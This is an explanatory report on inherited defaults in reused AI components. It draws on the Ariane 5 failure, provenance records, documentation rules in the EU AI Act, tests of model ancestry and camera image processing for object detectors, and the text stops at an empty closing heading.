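# Inherited defaults in reused AI components: how old design choices misdirect new systems, and how to audit for them

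## What an inherited default is and why reuse preserves it

Developers usually build an AI system by combining existing parts, such as a camera maker's image processing, another company's language model and a page of instructions from an earlier product. Each part contains choices that its makers made for an earlier use. An inherited default is one of these choices that stays in effect when the part is reused, whether or not it suits the new use. Engineers encountered this problem long before machine learning, and one of the best documented cases involves a rocket.

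### The Ariane 5 failure

On June 4, 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 meters, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

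The software included a function that aligns the unit before launch and gives meaningful results only while the rocket stands still on the pad. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons," so the function was still running about 40 seconds into the flight.

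During that time it calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The conversion produced an error, and the processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The standby unit had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had never occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

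Engineers knew that overflow was a danger. They examined the conversions, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they had to respect a workload limit of 80 percent and reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4 the horizontal value did stay in range. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, therefore called the accident a "reuse specification error", since the analysis was right for the old trajectory but the reused module didn't state precisely the condition it depended on. They wanted such conditions written in the code, where a test could check them. That would probably have helped, but only if somebody had compared the condition with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

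### Components and their defaults

A component is a separately made part of an AI system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, count system prompts, safety filters and retrieval systems as components, and note that the boundaries between them depend on the observer. A content moderation service can look like a single component to an outside auditor, but with internal access she would see a model, several filters and a review queue. An auditor therefore has to decide how far to take a system apart, and a default may be inside something she has treated as a single component.

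Upstream components feed into downstream ones. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) explains that these positions are relative for the organizations that supply AI. One company can be downstream of a chip maker and upstream of an app developer. Likewise, a model that interprets photographs is downstream of the camera and upstream of whatever acts on the interpretation.

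Five kinds of component need a short introduction.

A **tokenizer** cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. It uses a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. The model learns a separate set of numbers for each token, so developers must choose the vocabulary before training starts.

An **encoder** turns an image, a sound or a text into numbers that another model uses. The encoder's training determines which inputs get similar numbers and which details are lost. The downstream model receives only those numbers, so it cannot use any detail that the encoder lost.

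A **reward model** scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Whatever those people tended to prefer, for good reasons or bad, then influences every model trained with its scores.

A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. It does not change the model. Anyone with access can copy it into a new product in seconds, including lines that someone added to correct a fault in a different model.

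An **image signal processor** (ISP) is the hardware or software in a camera that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Each point on a typical sensor records a single color, so the ISP estimates the other colors at that point. It also adjusts the color balance, reduces noise, and sets brightness and contrast. Manufacturers have generally tuned these steps to please human viewers.

A default is any choice that stays in force until someone changes it, such as a vocabulary, a contrast curve or a standing instruction. It becomes an inherited default when someone reuses a component containing it for a new purpose and leaves the choice unchanged. AI models are often reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and traced which ones derived from which.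 One IBM language model had 146 recorded derivatives, some several generations removed from the original.

### Why a default persists

In the Ariane case, several conditions let an old choice survive a change of use. The first was that the part still fitted. The unit delivered its output over the same kind of connection, and the main computer accepted even a diagnostic pattern as a measurement. AI components are at least as permissive, since most of them exchange plain text or lists of numbers. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a catalog of failures drawn from 150 production incidents, reports that most AI failures return the status code for success with degraded content, so software that monitors only the codes will miss them. An unsuitable default can go unnoticed in the same way.

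The assumption was also hard to find. The Board found no justification for the unprotected variables in the source code, and it concluded that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the decision from outside reviewers. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, describe the same gap in other space projects. When engineers tried to use aircraft GPS receivers in spacecraft, the documents they received explained how the software worked but often not why it worked that way. Some design problems that never appeared on flights lasting minutes or hours could appear on much longer space missions. Missing reasons can also lead a team to remove an inherited choice that is correct and necessary. The Mars Climate Orbiter team reused software in which an equation included a conversion from imperial to metric units, without a clear comment. Because the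 new spacecraft had a different thruster, the team replaced the equation and unknowingly removed the conversion, and NASA lost the spacecraft.

The units passed the supplier's tests, which were rigorous and in some respects went beyond what Ariane 5 demanded, but never used the Ariane 5 trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the units. The original plan was to include the real units, but the project dropped it in 1992, partly on the grounds that they were already fully qualified as equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

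A good result on a component's own test can mislead in AI systems as well. *QUIVER* (2026) presents a method for measuring how small differences spread through a chain of AI components. In one system, a planner passed its output to a second component that composed the result. Most small differences in the planner's output shrank, but a minority changed a routing choice from one category to another and gave the user something quite different. A test of the planner alone would have shown it doing its job. This system did not involve reuse, but an auditor who relies on a supplier's old test scores would also miss effects that appear only when components are combined.

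Finally, keeping the function looked easier and safer than removing it. The Board presumed that the project thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless the change was proven necessary. Leveson and Weiss name fear of modifying reused modules as a factor in this accident and in the failed launch of a Milstar satellite. The fear is reasonable, as the Mars orbiter shows, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a function. The Board recommended the reverse, that no software function should run during flight unless the flight needs it.

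### When later parts depend on the default

In machine learning, unlike in the rocket, downstream models learn from the output of upstream components and come to depend on the defaults that shaped it.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is the classic statement of the problem. "Technical debt" is the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but require more maintenance later. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems build up a kind of debt that is hard to see by reading the code, because it lies in the relations between parts. One of their examples is an input signal that has long been miscalibrated. The model that uses it has probably adjusted to the error, so its behavior suddenly changes when someone upstream quietly corrects the signal.

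Suppose a signal reads 10 percent too high, and a model whose output should be proportional to the true value has learned to divide by 1.1. Its output is correct until the upstream team repairs the signal. The model still divides by 1.1, so users now get results that are about 9 percent too low.

Developers can also add layers of dependence on purpose. When a model for one task almost suits another, they may be tempted to train a small second model to correct the first one's output, and perhaps a third on top of that. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in a deadlock, where improving any single part makes the whole system worse. They also describe "glue code," the supporting code that moves data in and out of a general-purpose package. It may make up 95 percent of the code in a mature system, and it ties the system to the package's peculiarities because trying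 an alternative becomes too much work.

Their paper argues from experience at one company and gives no figures for how often these things happen. It also predates the practice of building products on large general-purpose models. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) add theory and experiments for that newer setting in *AI Supply Chains*. They compare a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further on narrower data, to a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each ingredient contributed. In their experiments, a fairness requirement on the upstream model changed the trade-off between fairness and performance that downstream developers faced, even when those developers defined fairness differently. They also note that a downstream organization may be unable to undo an upstream choice without changing suppliers.

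This is why repair is often harder in AI than it was for the rocket. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists switching off the alignment function after lift-off as one of the corrections. Nothing else in the flight relied on that function. But a team that replaces a tokenizer or an encoder may have to retrain everything downstream. This dependence also complicates a swap test, which compares two systems that differ in only one component, because a better component can score worse in a system that has adapted to the old one.

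### What reuse gains

Reuse can still be a good choice, because it spares a company the cost of training a powerful model from scratch and lets suppliers specialize. In conventional software, there is also evidence that reused parts contain fewer faults. *Component Based Development* (2010) cites a Hewlett-Packard study that found 0.9 defects per thousand lines in reused code and 4.1 in new code. An application with 68 percent reused code had 2.0 defects per thousand lines, about half the rate the company could have expected if all the code had been new.

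Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, searched a decade of publications for studies from industry and found eleven. Five linked systematic reuse to significantly fewer problems for a given amount of software, and three found gains in apparent productivity. The reviewers called the evidence sparse. In a separate study of a large telecom product, they again found fewer faults in the reused components, which the company had developed in-house and shared across related products.

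That last detail limits what the figures can support, because the purpose changes little within a product family and most old choices still fit. Low defect counts show that long use has removed many ordinary errors, but not that a part suits a use its makers never considered. The counts also come from hand-written code, not trained models. Even the savings can shrink as purposes diverge. Leveson and Weiss recall a NASA program in which the next project reused about 70 percent of the modules, but later projects reused so few that NASA never recovered the extra cost of making them reusable.

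An auditor should therefore expect most inherited defaults to be harmless, and many to be better than anything the current team would write in a hurry. Sculley and colleagues similarly argue that some technical debt is worth taking on, provided that someone keeps up with the maintenance it requires.

### What the term leaves out, and the word "misalignment"

Inherited defaults differ from deliberate tampering. Someone who poisons training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behavior, wants the later system to fail and tries to conceal the cause, whereas the maker of an inherited default usually did sound work and had nothing to hide. Investigators who suspect tampering therefore try to find out who had access to the component, while those conducting a provenance audit try to find out what it was for. They use records of each component's origin to find inherited defaults,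 then test whether those defaults still suit the new use.

A plain bug, unlike an inherited default, is wrong even for the original purpose. The two can be hard to separate, because reused code carries bugs too. Leveson and Weiss give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a software error that killed patients. The same error had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20. Suppliers sometimes leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't affect current users, and a new use can then expose it. Such an error began as a bug, but keeping it was a choice that suited the first use, so an audit of inherited defaults should catch it.

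Bias is inherited when it comes from a reused component, such as an encoder that another group trained years ago on other data. Collecting better data for the new task may not remove it. Bias in newly collected data is not inherited, because the current team chose the sources and can collect again.

In this report, "misalignment" means behavior that departs from what the present developers and users want, with no implication of hostile goals. The word is arguably too strong for many of these faults, and "misfit" would do just as well. In AI safety, "misalignment" often suggests a system that pursues goals its makers do not share, and a number format or a contrast curve has no goals. The broad sense is useful, though, because some inherited defaults do affect what a model tends to do. A reward model can pass on a preference that nobody wanted in the new product, as with the habit of using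 creature words in OpenAI's models. An auditor often cannot tell at the outset whether an odd behavior began with a learned preference or a conversion limit.

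## Recording where each component came from and what it was made for

An auditor starts by listing every component, drawing how they connect and writing a provenance record for each, because she rarely knows in advance which one will cause trouble. Much of this work will reveal no problems. But on Ariane 5, nobody compared the limit on one number with the new rocket's trajectory, and a provenance record is the easiest place to compare two such facts.

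### Drawing the system

Hopkins and colleagues represent an AI supply chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a component and an arrow from one component to another means that somebody used the first to produce the second. The first is a parent of the second, and every component further up the line is an ancestor. In one of their examples, a program recognizes printed text and a tool extracts information from the text. A model uses this information to predict how good a job candidate is, and a hiring tool uses the prediction.

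Their graphs contain only models and datasets. An auditor should add tokenizers, system prompts, camera software and anything else that carries defaults, and label each part with the organization that controls it. It also helps to draw solid arrows from a component to whatever developers trained from it, and dashed arrows to show where output flows while the system runs. A supplier's update to a running component affects users at once, whereas an update to a base model, the pretrained model from which developers train another, has no effect until somebody repeats that training.

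The drawing can reveal connections that no single developer sees, called hidden interactions by Hopkins and colleagues. A developer usually knows a component's parents and perhaps its grandparents, but not how the more distant ancestors relate to each other. Suppose a team fine-tunes a base model on a purchased dataset, part of which came from a source also used to train the base model. The finished model may be overconfident about the data it was trained on twice, and the team has no reason to check. A drawing can also expose loops, as when a language model writes articles that its maker later collects from the web to train the next version.

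An auditor can stop tracing a component's origins when she reaches parts whose makers started from raw data, or when nobody can answer her questions. Parts that nobody can explain still belong on the diagram, marked as unknown.

### Filling in a record

Each record needs eight fields: the source and version, the original purpose, the training data, the training objective, the expected input format, the default settings, the known limits, and the maintainer's name. The version should identify an exact file, because a supplier can replace a download without changing its name. The training objective is what the training process rewarded, which can differ from the original purpose. For example, a company may want an encoder for describing photographs but train it to match photographs with captions. The encoder is then never rewarded for capturing details that the captions leave out.

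The entries are useful only if they lead to tests. For each entry, the auditor writes a checkable statement of what must be true for the old choice to be harmless in the new system. The table below is a completed record for an invented case in which a company trains a new model on Spanish medical notes but keeps an older English model's tokenizer.

| Field | Entry | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|
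| Source and version | Public repository of an English language model, exact revision noted | The file in our product is identical to that revision |
| Original purpose | General English text generation | Spanish medical terms need more tokens than English ones |
| Training data | Vocabulary learned from English web text | Tokens rare in our data may be untrained |
| Training objective | Merge character sequences that often occur together | Drug names and doses split at points with no medical meaning |
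| Expected input format | Plain text with ordinary capitalization | Notes typed in capitals use many more tokens |
| Default settings | Cuts off input after 1,024 tokens | A long note loses its last lines without an error message |
| Known limits | None documented | No statement yet; ask the maintainer |
| Maintainer | Original team has stopped work; our data team is responsible | Our data team can correct a fault and release a new version |

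The row on training data shows how the conversion works. The new model learns the numbers for a token only when that token appears in its own training data, and some sequences that were common in English web text will hardly ever appear in Spanish medical notes. Their tokens may be untrained, and the model could respond strangely if a user enters one. To make this testable, the auditor sets a minimum count, for example that every token in the vocabulary should appear at least 100 times in the training data. The minimum is arbitrary, but the auditor can now check whether the data meets it.

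An entry such as "none documented" means only that nobody wrote anything down, so the auditor should note whom she asked and when. If nobody knows a component's original purpose or training data, it probably needs more testing than one with a full record.

### What gets lost between suppliers

Most of these entries depend on information that other organizations pass along. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well explanations of a model's decisions are preserved when they pass from one organization to another. In their scenario, an employer must explain a candidate's score, but the application has first gone through other companies' models.

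They studied explanations of how a model behaves near a single case. To produce one, a developer makes many small random changes to a candidate's data and records how the score changes. The explanation is the simple linear formula that best predicts the changes in the score, and it shows how strongly each input affects the result. LIME is a widely used method of this type. If the employer had access to the whole system, she could do this directly and get what the researchers call an end-to-end explanation. Without that access, she must explain her own model and combine the result with her suppliers' explanations.

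She combines them by multiplying, following the chain rule from calculus. If one more year of experience raises a supplier's score by 2 points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by 3, the extra year raises the hiring score by 6. But each explanation comes from a limited number of samples, so it contains some error, and multiplying compounds the errors.

Suppose five models in a row pass on two inputs unchanged, so both inputs matter equally. If each model's explanation overstates the effect of the first input by 10 percent and understates the effect of the second by 10 percent, the combined explanation gives them weights of 1.61 and 0.59. The first input then appears to matter 2.7 times as much as the second. Real errors would vary and partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that in a chain like this, the gap between the weights still tends to grow as the chain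 gets longer.

Their main theorem concerns a single line of *d* models. It measures error as the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true explanation, and it assumes that the sampling errors average to zero and are independent of everything upstream. For very small changes to the inputs, the result is:

error at the last model ≤ C^(d−1) × error at the first model + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

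Here C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and on the size of the sampling errors. The researchers also show that some chains reach this bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain if C is greater than 1. If every model dampens small changes enough to keep C below 1, the error stays limited, which fits the finding in *QUIVER* that most small differences shrank as they passed through a system.

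The experiment extended this to branching chains. The final model received input from several suppliers, each of which had several suppliers of its own, and the researchers varied the number of suppliers and levels. Every component was a small three-layer neural network. Models further upstream were larger and trained longer on more data, as they tend to be in practice. The artificial data had 12 input features drawn from two clusters. The researchers ran 50 trials and compared the two kinds of explanation for 100 inputs in each. They used 50 or 100 samples per LIME explanation and changed the inputs within a radius of 0.1 or 0.2.

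As chains grew longer and wider, the supply-chain and end-to-end explanations diverged in direction. The average squared difference between them rose for the median input and for the inputs with the largest differences. It seemed to fall slightly for the inputs where the two already agreed best, but those values were already tiny. The researchers also calculated how much a rejected candidate would have to change, following each explanation, before the decision flipped. The change was consistently larger under the supply-chain explanation, and the gap grew with the size of the chain. A candidate who followed that explanation would therefore have put in more effort than necessary, some of it on the wrong things.

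Hopkins and colleagues used toy networks, but they argue that this doesn't affect the result because they measured how faithful the explanations were, not how good the predictions were. It is less clear how far the finding applies to a provenance record. The researchers suggest caution about passing any kind of information along a chain, but a written sentence about a component's purpose doesn't degrade through multiplication, and anyone can copy it exactly. Instead, each supplier usually shortens the document. An auditor should therefore get the original maker's document wherever possible, rather than rely on the last supplier's summary. For claims about behavior, she should test the assembled system. Testing every upstream model separately is possible in principle, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and Hopkins and colleagues estimate that this could multiply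 the work many times over.

### Formats that already exist

An auditor can use existing formats for these records. A model card is a short document about a trained model. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for tools that generate such documents, lists the usual contents as intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A data card describes a dataset, including where the data came from, how people collected it and whom it represents. Datasheets are an older format that also describes datasets, by answering a list of questions that starts with why the makers created the dataset.

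Software companies use a bill of materials to record which components a program contains, with their versions and licenses. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training details, in a form that other programs can read. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, both now have fields for AI.

| Format | What it describes | Fields that capture original purpose | Fields that mostly identify the part |
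|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Intended use, out-of-scope use, limitations | Name, version, license |
| Datasheet or data card | One dataset | Reason for creating it, collection method, suitable uses | Name, version, publisher |
| CycloneDX | All parts of a system | Use cases and technical limitations, in a built-in model card | Name, type, version, supplier, license |
| SPDX | All parts of a system | Information about training and application, limitations, intended use of datasets | Name, version, supplier, download location |

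The "primary purpose" field in SPDX is easy to misread because it records the type of component, such as an application, a model or a dataset. An auditor who wants to know what the makers were trying to achieve has to look under intended use or use cases. None of these formats has a standard field for the reason behind a default setting, so a team should add it in a comment. Leveson and Weiss found that this information was missing when engineers reused aircraft receivers in space.

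Some tools create the parts list automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes one such tool, AIBoMGen, as recording datasets, software environment and file fingerprints during training and then signing the result. This gives good evidence that a file is the one in the record, but the record won't show what the component was made for unless someone entered that information.

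### How much documentation there is

Erfan and colleagues also measured how much of this information publishers provide. They collected data on 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They generated a CycloneDX bill of materials for each, using a tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The tool reads a model's public page and files, then scores the bill of materials out of 100 for the share of fields it could fill. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

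Every document contained the fields that CycloneDX requires, such as the version number. The fields that an auditor needs most were much emptier:

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| License | 73% |
| Type of tokenizer | 62% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
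| Intended use | 0% |

A filled field can mislead. Nearly all the documents had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. The zero for intended use may mislead too. Seven of the model card fields were empty for every model, which suggests that the tool failed to extract them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have influenced which fields appear. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which examined the model cards themselves, lists intended use among 11 topics that recur in them.

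*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Over 90 percent included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but several topics important for safety appeared in fewer than half. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports much less documentation, based on a manual check of 500 models. About 81 percent lacked all the basic details expected in a model card, 80 percent gave no information about training, and 74 percent gave none about evaluation. The results on evaluation differ so much that the samples or criteria must also differ a great deal, and neither result is a safe estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. An auditor can expect gaps but has to read each card to find them.

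A research paper is worth looking for first, though only 13.5 percent of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample had a link to one. Among models with both a linked paper and named datasets, 49 percent had documented technical limitations, compared with 7 percent of models with neither. However, *Model Hubs and Beyond* found that some well-documented models performed well and others did not.

### What suppliers must disclose in the European Union

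If a field stays empty, the auditor can ask the supplier, and in the European Union some suppliers have to answer. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

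Under the central rule, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, although providers may protect trade secrets. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which match much of a provenance record. They include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the types of system it can become part of, the release date, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the license. Where applicable, they also include the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. The list does not mention the training objective, and it covers default settings only where they appear in the instructions for use.

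A large exemption covers providers of free and open-source models, who do not have to supply this documentation if they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models that the law classifies as posing systemic risk. Open-source providers must still publish a summary of their training content.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission states in its answers to common questions that suppliers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so an auditor may find that the supplier of an older model does not have to comply yet.

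The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign it to publish contact information for requests for information about their models. They must normally provide additional information within 14 days if a downstream company needs it to understand the model or comply with the law. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model's release, which helps anyone auditing a product built on a version that the supplier has since replaced. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency rules.

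The code also requires a company that modifies somebody else's model, and becomes the legal provider of the result, to document only the modification. A complete and accurate file on a fine-tuned model may therefore contain nothing about the base model, and an auditor would need to ask for that record separately.

Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in employment or law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that gives an existing AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original provider must then share the necessary information, including known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. The original provider avoids these duties if it has clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers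 for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on what information they will provide, except for free and open-source components that are not general-purpose models. Under the amended *Article 113*, these rules apply to the main group of high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, so an auditor cannot yet rely on them in late 2026.

Even then, many components will fall outside the law. A tokenizer from a public repository or a small open-source encoder is usually not a general-purpose model, so its maker has no duty to explain what it was made for.

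### Testing a model's ancestry

If the record is missing or there is reason to doubt it, an auditor can test whether one model descends from another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so a descendant tends to resemble its parent.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to both models and counts how often their next tokens match. The tester avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete the same way.

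The share of matches means little on its own, since unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester also measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with each of a set of control models, which have similar abilities but are certainly not its ancestors. She concludes that the two models are related only if the suspected parent matches significantly better than every control. More controls mean more chances of a fluke, so she adjusts the threshold. With ten controls, the clearest difference must have a p-value of at most 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance at most once in 200 times if there were no real difference. The limit then rises step by step to 0.05 for the weakest difference.

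Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In the harder version, the tester has no suspected parent and must choose among all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were correct. It found 89 percent of the true relationships in a group of larger models and 82 percent in a group of smaller ones. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, almost every positive result was correct.

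Using more prompts can uncover more relationships between models but also produce more false reports. For the smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of correct reports from 95 to 92 percent. With more data, the test also picks up slight resemblances between models that merely learned from similar text. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55 percent for the larger models, which were all general-purpose, and below 10 percent for the more varied smaller ones. Someone testing a medical model needs other medical models as controls, or normal similarities within the field will look like common ancestry.

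The largest models in these trials had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and none of their makers were trying to defeat the test. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a real relationship. In the group of smaller models, 383 of 531 were descendants of another model. In a collection where descendants are rarer, a larger share of the positive results will be false.

An auditor with access to the weights can get stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models began from separate random starting points, as they would if neither was built from the other. Under certain assumptions about architecture and training, it gives exact p-values whatever data the models learned from. The researchers compared 21 open models in all 210 pairs and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a second test for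 models whose owners have changed the architecture or tried to disguise the origin. This test doesn't give exact p-values, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models. It can also show which parts of two models have a common origin, which could be especially useful in an audit because a developer may have reused only part of a model.

Either method can fill in only the source field. Two models with the same parent will also resemble each other, and a high rate of matching answers does not show which model came first, so the auditor has to compare release dates as well. Once she has identified the probable parent, she can copy the purpose, training data and default settings from its documentation into the descendant's record, marked as inferred until a test or the supplier confirms them.

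## Checking how images are captured and prepared

In a system that works from pictures, the camera is usually the component furthest upstream, but its settings are often missing from the provenance record and sometimes cannot be recovered. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) noted in *ISP4ML* that the labeled photo collections used to train vision models typically come from many unknown sensors and image processors, and that almost none include the original sensor readings. A model trained on such a collection has learned from images that were already processed to make good photographs.

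### From sensor to model input

Car makers first installed cameras to give drivers a view, and many of the same cameras now supply images to software that detects objects. Engineers usually tune car cameras by eye, so the picture depends on who tuned them, according to *Impact of ISP tuning on object detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023).

The table lists the main stages in a typical order, though manufacturers vary it. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the camera stages, and *Beyond RGB* (Gamrian, Barel and colleagues, 2025) describes the information that several of them can lose.

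| Stage | What it does | What the usual setting suits | What a model may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Estimates the colors that each sensor point did not record | Viewers who want full color and clean edges | Fine patterns, which can blur |
| Noise removal | Smooths out random speckle | Viewers who dislike grain | Faint texture |
| White balance | Scales the color channels so that gray surfaces look gray | Viewers who expect a white shirt to look white under any lamp | Detail in nearly overexposed areas |
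| Gamma | Brightens dark tones along a fixed curve | Displays and human eyesight | Some distinctions between bright tones |
| Saturation | Strengthens or weakens colors | The taste of whoever tunes the camera | Differences between colors, at either extreme |
| Sharpening | Exaggerates edges | Viewers who like a crisp picture | The true shape of an edge, if halos form around it |
| Compression | Discards detail to make the file smaller | Storage and transmission | Fine detail and some color |
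| Resizing | Changes the number of pixels | The model's original input size and the available memory | Small or distant objects |
| Cropping | Cuts off the margins | Photographs with the subject in the middle | Anything near the edge |
| Normalization | Subtracts an average value and divides by a typical spread | The images from the model's first training | Nothing directly, but values may leave the range it learned |

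Many cameras also apply tone mapping, which squeezes a wide range of brightness into the narrow range of a screen. Gamma has a similar effect, using a simple formula. At a common gamma of 2.2, a point at 1 percent of full brightness comes out at about 12 percent, so people can see more in the shadows.

The last three stages usually happen in software after the picture leaves the camera, and their defaults tend to come from an earlier model. If a team shrinks frames from 2,160 pixels high to 400 because its model once needed that size, a pedestrian 40 pixels tall becomes about 7 pixels tall. The normalization step may also still subtract an average brightness of 0.45 and divide by 0.22, values calculated from daylight photographs. A night scene with an average brightness of 0.05 then comes out at about −1.8, while a daylight scene comes out near zero.

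### How researchers score a detector

Most of the experiments on these stages use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and give it a label and a confidence score. The usual measure of their performance is mean average precision (mAP), which takes several steps to calculate.

A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 67 percent.

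The evaluator then sorts the predictions by confidence and works down the list. At each point she calculates precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarizes precision over all levels of recall for one type of object, and mAP is the mean over all types. mAP50 requires an overlap of at least 50 percent. The stricter mAP50–95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 50 to 95 percent. The box in the example would count at only four of them. Scores here run from 0 to 100 and are mAP50–95 unless stated otherwise. Scores are comparable only within one experiment, because datasets and detectors differ.

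### The night-driving experiment

In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) tested how much camera settings affect object detection at night. They took raw sensor data from the night scenes of the G-MIND driving dataset and processed it in 21 ways, varying gain (overall amplification), gamma, saturation, noise filtering and edge enhancement. They added two more versions, one with only gamma correction and one with no processing.

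They then fine-tuned four detectors on each of the 23 versions, which produced 92 models. The detectors covered three designs. Single-stage detectors find and label objects in one pass, two-stage detectors first propose regions and then label them, and the third design uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The researchers scored the models on each type of object in five distance bands, from 0 to 75 meters.

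Saturation had the largest effect. Across the range of saturation settings, the single-stage detector YOLOv8m lost 26.2 points, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN lost only 2.2. Gamma and gain had negligible effects. Single-stage detectors did about as well on raw input, which needs no processing, as they did with the default processing. Accuracy fell with distance at every setting.

Retraining probably explains the result for gamma and gain. Both mostly rescale brightness, which a model can learn to compensate for. An extreme saturation setting can make two different colors identical, and training can't recover the difference. But this loss of color information doesn't explain why Faster R-CNN's performance hardly dropped, since it was given the same images. An auditor who tested only that detector would have concluded that saturation was harmless.

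The experiment doesn't cover a team that changes its camera settings and keeps the old model, because every model had a chance to adapt. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that processing tuned for people is not optimal for machines at night, but the tie between raw and processed input shows mainly that single-stage detectors can do without that processing.

An earlier paper, *ReconfigISP* (2021), suggests that color may matter less than noise and contrast. Its researchers searched automatically for the best processing steps for detecting objects in driving scenes. The resulting steps produced visibly wrong colors but still beat the default settings of Lightroom, a photo editing program, by a large margin. This agrees with the Faster R-CNN result but conflicts with the one for YOLOv8m, so an auditor can't settle the question without testing her own detector.

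### Raw images and processing tuned for the task

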